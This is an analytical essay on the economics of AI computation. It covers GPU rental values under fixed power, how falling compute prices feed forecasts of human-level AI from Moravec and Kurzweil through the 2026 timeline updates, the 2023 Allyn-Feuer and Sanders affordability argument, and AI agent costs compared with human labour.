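| Rent per hour | Extra worth paying per chip, power plentiful | Extra worth paying per chip, power fixed |
|---|---|---|
| $1.33 (equal to cost) | $1,900 | $1,900 |
| $1.70 (October 2025) | $1,900 | $10,100 |
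| $2.95 (late November 2026) | $1,900 | $37,400 |

If power is plentiful, the new chip is worth only the electricity it saves over five years. If power is fixed, its value also includes the profit from a second chip that the site could not otherwise run. When rent just covers costs, that profit is zero and the two values are the same. The bottom row is based on the assumption that the high rents of 2026 last for five years, so $10,100 is a safer guide for a buyer.

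Scarce power also improves the prospects of superconducting computers. With plentiful power, imec's design would break even with 20,000 H100s at about $1.13 billion. At a site with fixed power, the same formula puts the break-even figure at $1.4 billion if the rent is $1.70 and $2.5 billion if it is $2.95. But filling a 28-megawatt site with these machines would add 1.1 million H100-equivalents, about three-quarters of what Colossus 2 has. A few such sites would probably bring rents down.

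Limited power is also a reason to replace old chips. If all chips rented at late November's price per unit of computation, enough A100s to match one H100 would earn about $2.70 an hour after electricity and upkeep. GB300s using the same power as those A100s would earn about $5.40 an hour, even after covering their purchase price, so an owner with no spare power would earn more by replacing the A100s. Replacing an H100 would raise hourly earnings only from about $2.80 to $3.00, which might not cover the cost of swapping the chips.

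Some owners generate their own electricity instead. At least three of the seven American sites in OpenAI's Stargate project will use on-site gas plants to avoid waiting for the grid, which saves time but probably raises costs, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*. If gas power cost twice as much as grid power, it would add about $3,800 per H100 over five years. At a rent of $2.95 an hour, each H100 earns about $14,200 a year above its costs, so paying double for electricity would be worthwhile if the site opened just over three months sooner.

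## Forecasts of AI built on the falling price of computation

Since at least the 1990s, forecasters have tried to predict when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much computation it needs and when someone could afford that much. Hans Moravec's 1998 hardware forecast was roughly right, while Ray Kurzweil's 2001 forecast was about 150 times too optimistic. Both had more trouble with other parts of the calculation, such as how much developers would be willing to spend.

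The price trend matters most in forecasts that look decades ahead. A prominent forecast from November 2026 looks only a year or two ahead and relies mainly on evidence that AI is speeding up AI research.

### How a price trend becomes a date

A forecaster needs four numbers: the computation required (*F*, in FLOP), the budget (*B*), the FLOP that a dollar buys today (*P*) and the yearly growth in that figure (*g*). After *t* years the budget buys *B* × *P* × (1 + *g*)^*t*, which is enough when

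*t* = ln(*F* ÷ (*B* × *P*)) ÷ ln(1 + *g*)

Suppose an AI system takes 10³⁰ FLOP to train and a developer will pay $1 billion. In the worked example for the H100, a dollar bought about 10¹⁸ FLOP in 2025, so $1 billion bought about 10²⁷, a thousandth of what the system needs. If computation per dollar grows 25% a year, training becomes affordable after 31 years, in 2056. At 49% a year, Epoch AI's estimate for recent AI chips, that takes 17 years, until 2042.

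| Growth in computation per dollar | Years to wait | If the system needs ten times as much | If the budget also doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 31 | 41 | 7.5 |
| 36% | 22 | 30 | 6.9 |
| 49% | 17 | 23 | 6.3 |

The middle row uses the fastest improvement that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought likely. The price trend hardly matters in the last column, because most of the growth there comes from spending, but the budget would have to reach $80 billion to $190 billion.

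### Moravec, Kurzweil and the $1,000 brain

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998), a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, estimated that matching the brain would take 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). He based this on the retina, whose job engineers had already imitated in robot vision. A program needs about 1,000 MIPS to detect edges and motion as well as a human retina does, and the brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. He expected humanlike machines to make economic sense once 100 million MIPS cost about $1,000, which he predicted for the 2020s.

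The hardware arrived more or less when Moravec had forecast. His 100 million MIPS is about 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s, by a conversion that Grace (2015) used to check his graph. In 2025 an H100 supplied 3.8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s per $1,000 of its price. The comparison is generous because the chip reaches that rate only on 16-bit matrix arithmetic, and the server and network roughly double its cost. Moravec had lost some confidence in his forecast by 2009. AI Impacts' *Preliminary prices for human-level hardware* notes that he then expected the remaining gap to take another 20 to 30 years to close, apparently because he thought prices were falling more slowly.

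His $1,000 threshold is harder to defend. As AI Impacts points out, a $1,000 machine that works 40 hours a week for a few years costs about 16 cents an hour, and most workers cost far more. Grace calculated that hardware equivalent to a brain became cheaper than a $100-an-hour worker in about 2009, if Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power was right. No computer could do such a worker's whole job in 2009, so either the estimate was too low or the necessary software didn't exist.

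Moravec also doubted that anyone would dedicate a $20 million supercomputer to developing one artificial human. Developers have since spent far more on single training runs, because they can copy a trained model and sell its use to millions of people. Moravec foresaw that large computers would train programs for smaller machines to run, but he based his forecast date on the price of the smaller machine.

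Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, estimated the brain's capacity from its parts:

10¹¹ neurons × 1,000 connections each × 200 calculations per second = 2 × 10¹⁶ per second

Kurzweil predicted that this would cost $1,000 around 2023 and one cent around 2037. For the price to fall 100,000-fold in 14 years, computation per dollar must grow by a factor of 2.3 a year. He believed the growth rate was itself rising, from a doubling every three years early in the twentieth century to a doubling every year by 2001.

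In an interview, Bessemer Venture Partners' *AI escape velocity*, Kurzweil described a version of his chart that runs from 1939 to 2023 and ends at 130 billion calculations per second per dollar. That is 1.3 × 10¹⁴ for $1,000, about 150 times less than he had predicted. Over the whole chart, computation per dollar doubled every 1.6 years on average. If it grew 49% a year, it would reach the level he predicted in about 2036.

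He had argued that a large error in the brain estimate would move the date by only a few years. That holds if computation per dollar doubles every year, because a tenfold error then moves the date by 3.3 years. The same error moves it by 5.8 years if growth is 49% a year, and by more than 10 years if growth is 25%. Kurzweil's brain estimate is 200 times Moravec's, which shifts the date by 13 years even at 49% growth.

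Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* also took total spending into account. As AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the argument, $1,000 will buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second in the early 2030s, and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computation. One year's purchases would then supply 10²⁶ calculations per second, about half of Kurzweil's estimate for all human brains combined. He put the singularity, a period of change too fast for people to follow, at around 2045. AI Impacts concludes that this date seems to come largely from extrapolating hardware and guessing how much machine computation would be needed to transform society.

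### The long price record

The most careful history of computing costs does not show the steady acceleration that Kurzweil describes. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) compared the speed of 253 devices with that of a person using pencil and paper. It found that the cost of a computation fell by a factor of about 7 trillion between 1850 and 2006. Nearly all of the fall came after a sharp break in the trend around 1944. Before then, progress in computing was little faster than in the rest of the economy.

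Nordhaus's figures show how much a forecast depends on the years chosen for the trend, though he made no prediction about AI. Computation per dollar grew about 24% a year from 1975 to 1985 and 110% a year in the following decade. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to 2022 and found that progress had slowed, especially after 2015. The table converts both studies' logarithmic rates into ordinary yearly growth.

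| Hardware and period | Growth in computation per dollar | Years for a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| All computers, 1945–1980 | 45% | 19 |
| All computers, after 1980 | 90% | 11 |
| Ordinary processors, 2000–2005 | 57% | 15 |
| Ordinary processors, 2005–2015 | 23% | 33 |
| Ordinary processors, 2015–2022 | 3% | 214 |
| GPUs, 2006–2015 | 39% | 21 |
| GPUs, 2015–2022 | 21% | 37 |
| AI chips, 2023–2025 (Epoch AI) | 49% | 17 |

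The rows aren't strictly comparable because Nordhaus included running costs, whereas Coyle and Hampton used chip prices and counted only 32-bit arithmetic for GPUs. Even so, someone extrapolating from ordinary processors in 2022 would have concluded that cheaper computation would bring little further progress, just before AI chips began a burst of improvement.

### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting Transformative AI with Biological Anchors* (2020), written for the funder Open Philanthropy, tried to forecast when AI would become "transformative", meaning that its impact would be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. The forecast accounted for simultaneous changes in computing prices, spending and algorithms. Cotra considered several estimates of the computation needed for training. One of the lowest, about 10²⁴ FLOP, was the amount a human brain performs while growing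 up. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, was the amount all animal nervous systems performed during evolution.

Cotra assumed that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, so that a dollar would buy 32% more computation each year, before eventually leveling off. Cotra also assumed that algorithms would improve, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double about every two years, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. On these assumptions, Cotra gave roughly even odds that someone could afford to train transformative AI by 2050.

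The price assumption looks reasonable so far, since 32% lies between the 21% that Coyle and Hampton measured for GPUs after 2015 and Epoch AI's 49%. Cotra's $1 billion was also close, since at Epoch AI's growth rate, training costs passed that level around October 2025. The later spending path is already too low, at about $2 billion in 2027, less than half of what Epoch AI's rate implies. In 2022 Cotra moved the median date earlier, to about 2040, partly by adopting a less demanding definition of "transformative".

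The amount of computation required is far less certain than the price. At 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, 10²⁴ FLOP costs about $1 million, which many companies can afford, while 10⁴¹ FLOP costs nearly a billion times the world's yearly output. If computation per dollar grew 49% a year, it would take 98 years to increase by a factor of 10¹⁷, the ratio between these two amounts. Cotra gave most weight to values in between, but even within that range, an error of a few orders of magnitude changes the forecast date more than any plausible error in the price trend over the next decade.

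### How uncertain is a price trend?

In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (2016), Doyne Farmer and François Lafond treated the cost of a technology as a random walk with drift. Each year the logarithm of the cost falls by a fixed amount, the drift, plus or minus a random shock. Shocks are permanent, so a bad year shifts the whole future path instead of correcting itself the year after. In the simplest version, the variance of the forecast error after τ years is

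σ² × (τ + τ²/*m*)

where σ is the typical size of a shock and *m* is the number of years of data behind the trend. The first term comes from shocks that have yet to happen. The second comes from misjudging the drift, an error that repeats every year and so grows with the square of the horizon.

Each entry in the table is the factor by which the true cost could plausibly be higher or lower than the forecast, at 95% confidence. The entries are for a technology whose shocks are typically about 20% a year, a value chosen for illustration.

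| Forecast horizon | Trend from 3 years of data | Trend from 20 years of data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.6 | 1.5 |
| 10 years | 13 | 4.6 |
| 30 years | About 1,200 | 30 |

For a technology improving 49% a year, a factor of 4.6 equals about four years of progress and a factor of 1,200 about 18. Epoch AI's estimate covers only three years. Using twelve quarterly figures instead of three yearly ones makes it little more precise, because the precision of a drift estimate depends on the length of the period. Farmer and Lafond tested their method on past data for more than 50 technologies and found that shocks in neighbouring years tend to be related, which widens the bands further.

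### Does time or production lower the cost?

Moore's law describes progress as a function of time, with cost falling as e^(−*μt*). The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different pattern in 1936, after finding that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% with every doubling of the number built. In Wright's law, cost depends on *Q*, the total produced so far:

cost = *A* × *Q*^(−*w*)

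If *Q* grows at a steady exponential rate *r*, this becomes *A* × e^(−*wrt*), which also falls at a steady rate over time. The two laws then fit the data equally well. In 2013, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared the laws on 62 technologies and found that they predicted costs about equally well, with Wright's slightly ahead.

They give different forecasts when output suddenly speeds up or slows down. If total production of AI chips grows 2.5-fold a year, as sales of computing power have recently, and computation per dollar grows 49%, *w* is

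ln 1.49 ÷ ln 2.5 ≈ 0.44

so each doubling of production raises computation per dollar by about 35%. In 2023, sales of computing power grew roughly sixfold, according to Epoch AI. Had total production grown as fast, Wright's law would have predicted a 2.2-fold gain in computation per dollar that year, compared with 1.49-fold from a steady trend in time.

Computation per dollar actually grew only about 6% a year until mid-2024. Both laws predicted faster growth, and Wright's was further off. This is weak evidence against Wright's law, because the law is about what chips cost to make, not what they sell for. NVIDIA may have learned to make H100s more cheaply while scarcity let it keep the price up. Some of what the industry learned may also have been usable only in the next generation of chips.

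The choice between a trend in time and Wright's law matters more if production stops growing. If chipmakers held yearly output of computing power constant from now on, a trend in time would still have computation per dollar growing by 49% a year. Under Wright's law, that growth would slow to 23% in the first year and 7% in the fifth, because total production to date would grow by only 60% and 18% in those years. A forecaster who expects AI spending to level off should therefore not assume that prices will keep falling at the old rate.

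### A physical ceiling: GATE

Computation per dollar cannot keep rising forever, because each operation takes some energy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, sets a limit for CMOS chips. It starts from an H100 that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and costs around $30,000, so each dollar of purchase price buys about 10¹⁸ FLOP per year. The worked example also gave 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, but only by coincidence, because it counted all costs and assumed only 40% utilisation.

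The ceiling comes from an estimate that CMOS chips could at best reach about 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule with 4-bit numbers. *GATE* assumes that electricity falls to one cent per kilowatt-hour, so that a dollar buys 3.6 × 10⁸ joules:

5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule × 3.6 × 10⁸ joules per dollar ≈ 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar

That is 10²³ FLOP per year per dollar when spread over a ten-year life. The calculation counts only the cost of electricity, so a chip could reach the limit only if it cost almost nothing to buy. The table splits the improvement into steps, starting from an H100 running on electricity that costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour.

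| Change | Gain | FLOP per year per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| H100 at its purchase price | | 10¹⁸ |
| Electricity becomes the only cost, over ten years | 5 times | 5 × 10¹⁸ |
| Electricity falls from 10 cents to 1 cent | 10 times | 5 × 10¹⁹ |
| 16-bit energy efficiency reaches the CMOS limit | 220 times | 10²² |
| Chips use 4-bit numbers instead of 16-bit | 16 times | 2 × 10²³ |

*GATE* rounds the result down to 10²³, which leaves five orders of magnitude of improvement. At 49% a year this takes

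ln 100,000 ÷ ln 1.49 = 11.5 ÷ 0.399 ≈ 29 years

At the 25% rate, chips take 52 years to reach the ceiling. For work that needs 16-bit numbers, the ceiling is about a tenth as high, and chips could reach it in 23 years at the faster rate.

In the model itself, progress slows well before the ceiling. *GATE* multiplies the growth rate by the share of the distance to the ceiling that remains, measured in orders of magnitude, so growth is half as fast once chips are halfway there. If growth began at 49% a year and nothing else changed it, computation per dollar after 29 years would be about 10²¹·², roughly a seventieth of the ceiling. The model's starting rate is lower, 27.5% a year, though more spending on research can raise it.

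Epoch AI warns that other bottlenecks may stop progress before energy does, and it isn't sure that chips can combine the best energy efficiency with the lowest electricity price. It therefore gives a range of 10²¹ to 10²⁵, which would take 17 to 40 years to reach at a constant growth rate of 49% a year. The purchase price could well be one of these earlier bottlenecks, since it makes up most of an H100's cost today.

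Even at the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar, cheap hardware may not be enough to make human-level AI affordable. *GATE* cites a median estimate by the researcher Tom Davidson that training such an AI would take 10³⁶ FLOP, which would cost $1 trillion at that price. A forecast based on this estimate therefore also depends on better algorithms.

### Forecasts in 2025 and 2026

Algorithms have already lowered the cost of some AI systems faster than hardware has. In their work on how AI capabilities spread, Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Hardware price-performance was doubling every two years, which would have cut the cost only fourfold, but it fell about two-hundredfold. Many newer forecasts therefore use "effective compute", the amount of computation multiplied by the improvement in algorithms.

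Hardware prices become important again if spending slows. In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025), Whitfill, Snodin and Becker argued that the length of task AI can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person, grows at a rate proportional to the growth rate of computation, partly because researchers need computation to discover better algorithms. Using OpenAI's projections of its own computing, they estimated that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability about seven years later than the past trend suggests.

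By the same rule, if spending stopped growing, training computation would rise 1.49-fold a year instead of fivefold, and progress would fall to about a quarter of its former speed. If computation per dollar grew by 25% a year, progress would fall to about a seventh of its former speed. The argument assumes that AI won't speed up research enough to make up for scarce computation. The AI Futures Project's forecasts centre on the possibility that it will.

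That group wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025 in which AI takes over its own development during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) found that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. They also expected growth in training computation to slow. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) used the length of coding tasks that AI could handle, the speedup it gave programmers, and AI revenue to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. Hardware helps determine when developers reach that amount, but the estimate of the amount depends on evidence about AI's abilities.

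The forecast of November 2026 moved further from hardware. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It estimated that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, on a score that combines many tests. METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, which gives an AI-driven speedup of

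1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, call METR's report the biggest reason for their new forecast. They now think an AI able to replace a company's whole team of human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

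METR judged that changes in the growth of training computation did not explain the acceleration, but the public version of its report leaves out the supporting evidence, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article. The article reports that when METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, the speedup ranged from 1.1 times, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9 times. Most of the tests have clear goals and answers that a computer can check, so progress on less tidy research may have been slower.

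Even the most aggressive version of Lifland and colleagues' model had put the chance of a 1.7-fold speedup by November below 4%. To use the new estimate, they kept only the simulated futures that matched it, which gave a median date of February 2027. That result depends on a small and previously unlikely set of simulations. Their simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, so the general conclusion depends less on the model, though several of these extrapolations use the same evidence from Anthropic.

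Hardware prices can barely affect a forecast this short. If computation per dollar grows by 49% instead of 25% over one year, a developer gets only 19% more computation for the same money. If the acceleration fades and human-level AI takes another 30 years, the same difference in growth rates will give the developer nearly 200 times as much.

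## The 2023 argument that human-level AI would stay too expensive

In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders argued that AI able to do nearly all human work was very unlikely to be affordable by 2043. They put the chance of such AI by that date at 0.4%, while the judges of the contest they were entering put it at roughly 10% to 45%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached their estimate by dividing the route into ten steps and multiplying their probabilities. The least likely step, at 16%, was that the AI would cost less than $25 an hour to run.

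The 2023 argument's claim that no new kind of device would make human-level AI affordable still looked right in late 2026. Its forecast for chips had probably been a little too cautious. Its estimate of the computation required was far too high for the work that AI could already do, but remained untested for much of the economy, including nearly all physical work.

### From the brain to a price per hour

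The argument begins with the brain's computing rate. Cotra's 2020 forecast used 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and another researcher, Joseph Carlsmith, gave a range of 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders chose the top of Carlsmith's range for two reasons:

- Real neurons are complicated. Researchers who trained an artificial network to predict the output of one brain cell needed about 1,000 artificial neurons to do it.
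- The lower estimates count a calculation only when a neuron fires, about once a second. A neuron also processes its inputs when it stays silent, and it can fire about 100 times a second.

Together these raise Cotra's figures by a factor of 100,000, to between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP/s.

They then priced that computation on the H100. They assumed 10¹⁵ useful FLOP/s, which is about half the chip's 8-bit peak, and a rent of $2.50 an hour. The lowest cloud price in May 2023 was $4.76, so the rent allowed for a large discount. A dollar an hour therefore paid for 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, and the human-level AI would cost

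10²⁰ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = $250,000 an hour

or $2.5 million at the higher brain estimate. To get below $25, the cost had to fall by a factor of 10,000 to 100,000. In practice it had to fall further, because the $25 also had to cover training the AI and, for physical jobs, a robot.

The argument's weak point is the factor of 1,000 for complicated neurons, because copying a cell's electrical behaviour in detail may take far more computation than performing the cell's function. Moravec's estimate, which was based on the retina's function rather than its cells, is 2.5 million times smaller than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's lower figure.

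### Where the 16% comes from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered ten possibilities for how much computation AI would need, from 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less up to 10²⁵ or more, and gave each a 10% chance, rather than assuming that AI would need as much as a brain. They also gave a 50% chance that computation per dollar would improve about tenfold by 2043, 40% for a hundredfold gain, 6% for a thousandfold gain and 2% for ten-thousandfold or more. The table combines the two sets of odds.

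| Computation the AI needs | Cost per hour in 2023 | Chance of falling below $25 by 2043 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP/s or less | $25 or less | 98% |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | $250 | 48% |
| 10¹⁸ FLOP/s | $2,500 | 8% |
| 10¹⁹ FLOP/s | $25,000 | 2% |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s or more | $250,000 or more | Close to zero |

With a 10% weight on each row, the total is (98 + 48 + 8 + 2) ÷ 10, or about 16%. This total is sensitive to the exact threshold. For example, if AI needs 10¹⁷ FLOP/s and hardware improves exactly tenfold, the cost equals the $25 threshold, which they counted as a failure. Counting every such tie as a success would raise the total to about 25%.

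More than three-fifths of the 16% comes from the top row. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged this dependence. They were more than 99% sure that if affordable human-level AI existed by 2043, it would be because it needed far less computation than the brain.

The 2023 paper gives good reasons why AI might need less computation than a human brain. A computer can do arithmetic with a few thousand transistors, while a person uses billions of neurons. An AI that answers telephones doesn't need the equivalent of a visual cortex or a sense of smell. Language models also learn from words, which are already a compressed description of the world. But AI might instead need more computation than a brain, because evolution has spent a very long time making brains efficient and the first version of an invention is usually wasteful.

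### Why they expected no help from new devices

At the higher brain estimate, one AI would need a million H100s, which would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour, so cheaper chips alone would not make it affordable. Cheaper electricity would not be enough either, because a hundred million such AIs, at a gigawatt each, would use 10¹⁷ watts, about as much power as all the sunlight reaching the Earth. Each operation would therefore have to use much less energy, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders pointed to a physical limit on transistors.

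A voltage turns a transistor on and off. Even below the turn-on voltage, some current leaks through, because heat gives a few electrons enough energy to cross the barrier. To reduce that leakage tenfold, the voltage has to drop by at least

ln 10 × *kT*/*q* = 2.3 × 26 millivolts ≈ 60 millivolts

where *k* is Boltzmann's constant, *T* is the temperature (here 300 kelvin, about room temperature) and *q* is the charge of an electron. A switch that leaks 100,000 times less when off than at its turn-on point therefore needs a swing of at least 300 millivolts. New materials and shapes don't change this, as long as the electrons have to climb over the barrier.

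The limit matters because switching energy depends on the square of the voltage. Lowering the supply from 0.7 volts to 0.3 would reduce that energy by a factor of 5.4, far less than the factor of about 10,000 that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were looking for. The transistors would also switch more slowly.

Cooling lowers the limit in proportion to the temperature, to about 15 millivolts at 77 kelvin. If the supply voltage could fall by the same proportion, the switching energy would fall about 15-fold, slightly more than the 12-fold saving needed to offset the refrigeration. At 4 kelvin the limit is under 1 millivolt, but refrigeration takes far more power. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders dismissed a transistor technology at that temperature as "wildly expensive" and said there was too little helium for it.

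Some devices avoid the limit. In a tunnel transistor, electrons pass through the barrier instead of over it, and factories could make them with much the same process as ordinary transistors. Sanders considered this the most promising candidate. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 20% chance that any device cheaper and more efficient than ordinary transistors would be ready for mass production by about 2035. If one was, they gave a 5% chance that it would be more than ten times better and a 30% chance that the industry could scale it up in time. Multiplying these gives a 0.3% chance of all three.

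They estimated the time needed from the history of the silicon transistor. They listed six improvements and the years each took to go from first prototype to high-volume manufacture. Strained silicon was the quickest at about 12 years, a new insulating material based on hafnium took about 40, and the average was roughly 25. All six changed an existing product or the way factories printed it, so a complete replacement would probably take longer.

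A replacement for silicon also has to start without customers. Early silicon transistors were expensive and worked poorly, but some buyers bought them because they had nothing better. A new device that is expensive and works poorly has to compete with good silicon, so investors must fund all of its early years. If the device did become a threat, TSMC, which had a gross margin of 59% in 2022, could cut its prices.

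This part of the argument has held up best. By December 2026, no superconducting, optical or quantum machine could do general AI work more cheaply than GPUs. Historical delays also suggest that any device in wide use by 2043 would already have to exist in a laboratory. Several do, but most still lack a basic requirement, such as enough memory.

### The hardware forecast against 2026 prices

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their hardware forecast on the improvement from the A100 to the H100. In their table of Nvidia systems, computation per dollar rose 2.1-fold in about three years, or roughly 27% a year. Fifteen years at that rate gives a 38-fold gain. They left the last five years before 2043 for building enough of the resulting chips.

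Epoch AI's later estimate of 49% a year would mean a roughly 400-fold gain over the same period, but it rests on too few years of data to refute the 2023 argument yet.

Renters have done much worse than buyers. In late November 2026, an H100 rented for $2.95 an hour, so a dollar an hour paid for 3.4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP/s. That is 15% less than Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's figure for 2023, which assumed a hypothetical bulk price of $2.50. Measured from the actual 2023 price of $4.76, the rent had fallen by 38%, but computation per dollar had still risen only about 15% a year. With either 2023 price, hardware had closed very little of the gap they described.

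### The price of a given ability

Software has cut the cost of AI much faster. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly the price of achieving a given test score fell between April 2024 and November 2025. They calculated this price by multiplying the number of tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged per token. This is a better measure than the price per token alone, because newer models often write far more tokens before answering.

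They then fitted a trend to price, holding the score constant. Their main results use only models that beat every earlier one on either price or score, since a careful buyer would ignore the rest. The three tests cover difficult science questions (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (a mock AIME) and fixing bugs in real software (SWE-bench Verified). The table shows how many times cheaper the same score became each year, with 90% confidence intervals.

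| Test | All models | Open-weight models | Open-weight models, hardware gains removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 5.3 (2.4–11.5) | 4.6 (2.2–9.6) | 3.2 |
| Mathematics | 11.7 (5.3–25.9) | 4.7 (1.9–11.3) | 3.3 |
| Software bugs | 4.7 (0.7–32) | Too few models | Too few models |

Competition should keep the price of an open-weight model close to its cost, so the second column leaves out most of the price cuts that came from shrinking profit margins. To remove hardware progress, Gundlach and colleagues assumed that the cost of computation fell 30% a year. Their source instead reports that performance per dollar rose 30% a year, which is a smaller cut in cost. With that figure, the yearly price drop left after removing hardware progress would be about 3.5-fold. With Epoch AI's newer estimate of a 49% rise, it would be about 3.1-fold. Under either estimate, better algorithms and training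 made the same result roughly three times cheaper every year.

Suppose an AI that could do any job initially cost $250,000 an hour. If hardware alone improved, at 27% a year, the price would take 39 years to fall below $25 an hour. If the price fell fivefold each year, it would take less than six years.

The data cover only 19 months, so it is unclear whether such a fast decline can last. The software result is so imprecise that the price of fixing bugs may not have fallen at all. The rate of decline also depends on which models are included. Across all open-weight models, the price of achieving a given science score fell only 1.2-fold a year, and the confidence interval includes a price increase. Prices also fell much faster for high scores (31-fold a year in the top group) than for low ones (1.7-fold).

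Meanwhile, the best models have become more expensive to run. The cost of achieving a record score rose 3- to 18-fold a year because the leading models were larger and did more reasoning. On the science questions, about half of the improvement over time disappears when cost is held constant. OpenAI's o3 model is an extreme case. In December 2024, it cost about $3,000 per task at its highest setting on ARC-AGI, a set of small visual puzzles.

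These trends are consistent with each other if a new ability starts out expensive and then gets cheaper quickly. The answer to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's question depends on how expensive human-level AI would be when it first worked, which can't be learned from tests that current models can pass.

### What AI agents cost compared with people

The computation in a working language model is tiny by the standards of the 2023 estimate. A model with 405 billion weights that uses all of them for every token, and writes 100 tokens a second, performs

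2 × 405 billion × 100 ≈ 8 × 10¹³ FLOP/s

which is less than a millionth of the lower brain figure. At the paper's price it would cost about 20 cents an hour. Ornn's figures for open-weight models on busy chips give a similar answer, 4 to 13 cents for an hour's output at that speed. An agent, meaning a model that carries out a task over many steps, costs more because it also has to read files and earlier results. Even if that multiplied the cost by 100, it would come to between $4 and $20 an hour.

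A low hourly cost is useful only if the AI can complete the work. The best-known measure of this ability is METR's time horizon, which is how long a task would take a skilled person if a model can complete it half the time. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that graphs of this measure leave out the cost of running the AI. If newer models completed longer tasks only at a much higher cost per hour of human work, the trend would be weak evidence that AI could replace workers. Ord found moderate evidence that these hourly costs were rising.

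METR's data also support a more optimistic view. One measure is the cost of running an AI on a task divided by what a person would be paid to do it. At each model's 50% time horizon, this ratio has not risen across successive leading models. When spending on the AI was capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons still doubled about every three months. Among the tasks that models completed, longer ones did not cost more relative to human pay, but this result excludes money spent on failures, which are more common on long tasks.

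The possible cost of failure is the subject of *Agent economics*, a simple model of when an agent is worth using. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time on tasks of length *h*, and each further *h* hours halves its chance of success. If it costs *a* dollars per hour of human work attempted, then each success on a task of length *T* costs, on average,

*a* × *T* × 2^(*T*/*h*)

A person paid *w* dollars an hour costs *w* × *T*. The two break even when

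*T* = *h* × log₂(*w*/*a*)

In this model, reliability matters far more than price. If the agent costs 1/32 of the wage, it is cheaper than a human worker on tasks up to five times *h*. Halving its price raises that limit only to six times *h*, while doubling *h* raises it to ten times the original *h*.

The model assumes that repeated attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a failure at no cost. In practice, an AI that fails a task once is more likely to fail it again. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, Wiblin gives METR's rule of thumb for tasks at the 50% horizon: AI models always complete about a third of them, sometimes complete another third and never complete the rest. Paying for more attempts helps only with the tasks that the AI sometimes completes, so an employer would still need people for those it never completes.

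The horizon can be very long when there is enough money and results are easy to check. *Redwood Research's AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, as of March 2026, it is between a month and several years for software tasks of this kind, on a budget similar to the cost of a person. The estimate is tentative and based on a few demonstrations, including a compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely alone. The horizon is much shorter at 90% reliability.

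The human cost is also uncertain. METR pays skilled programmers who have never seen the software, and Wiblin thinks an employee who knew it well might sometimes need only a tenth of the time. An agent that cost 1/32 as much as METR's programmer would then cost nearly a third as much as the employee, and an hour spent finding a mistake could easily cancel the remaining saving.

According to Wiblin, Anthropic's gross margin on running its models rose from 38% to over 70% in the year to May 2026. At 70%, customers pay more than three times what it costs to serve them, excluding research and training. This weakens the common objection that AI only looks cheap because companies sell it at a loss.

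By 2026, AI clearly cost less than human labor for well-specified software work. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had thought this would require a 10,000-fold improvement or more. Hardware contributed little to the change, which happened because AI needed far less computation than they estimated the brain uses. They had said this was the most likely way it would happen.

### Dettmers, Fu and the remaining gains from chips

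A later argument about physical limits drew a direct reply. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, published in December 2025, Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argued that GPUs had reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Since then, he wrote, chipmakers had relied on features they could add only once, such as matrix units, high-bandwidth memory and shorter number formats. He expected improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027.

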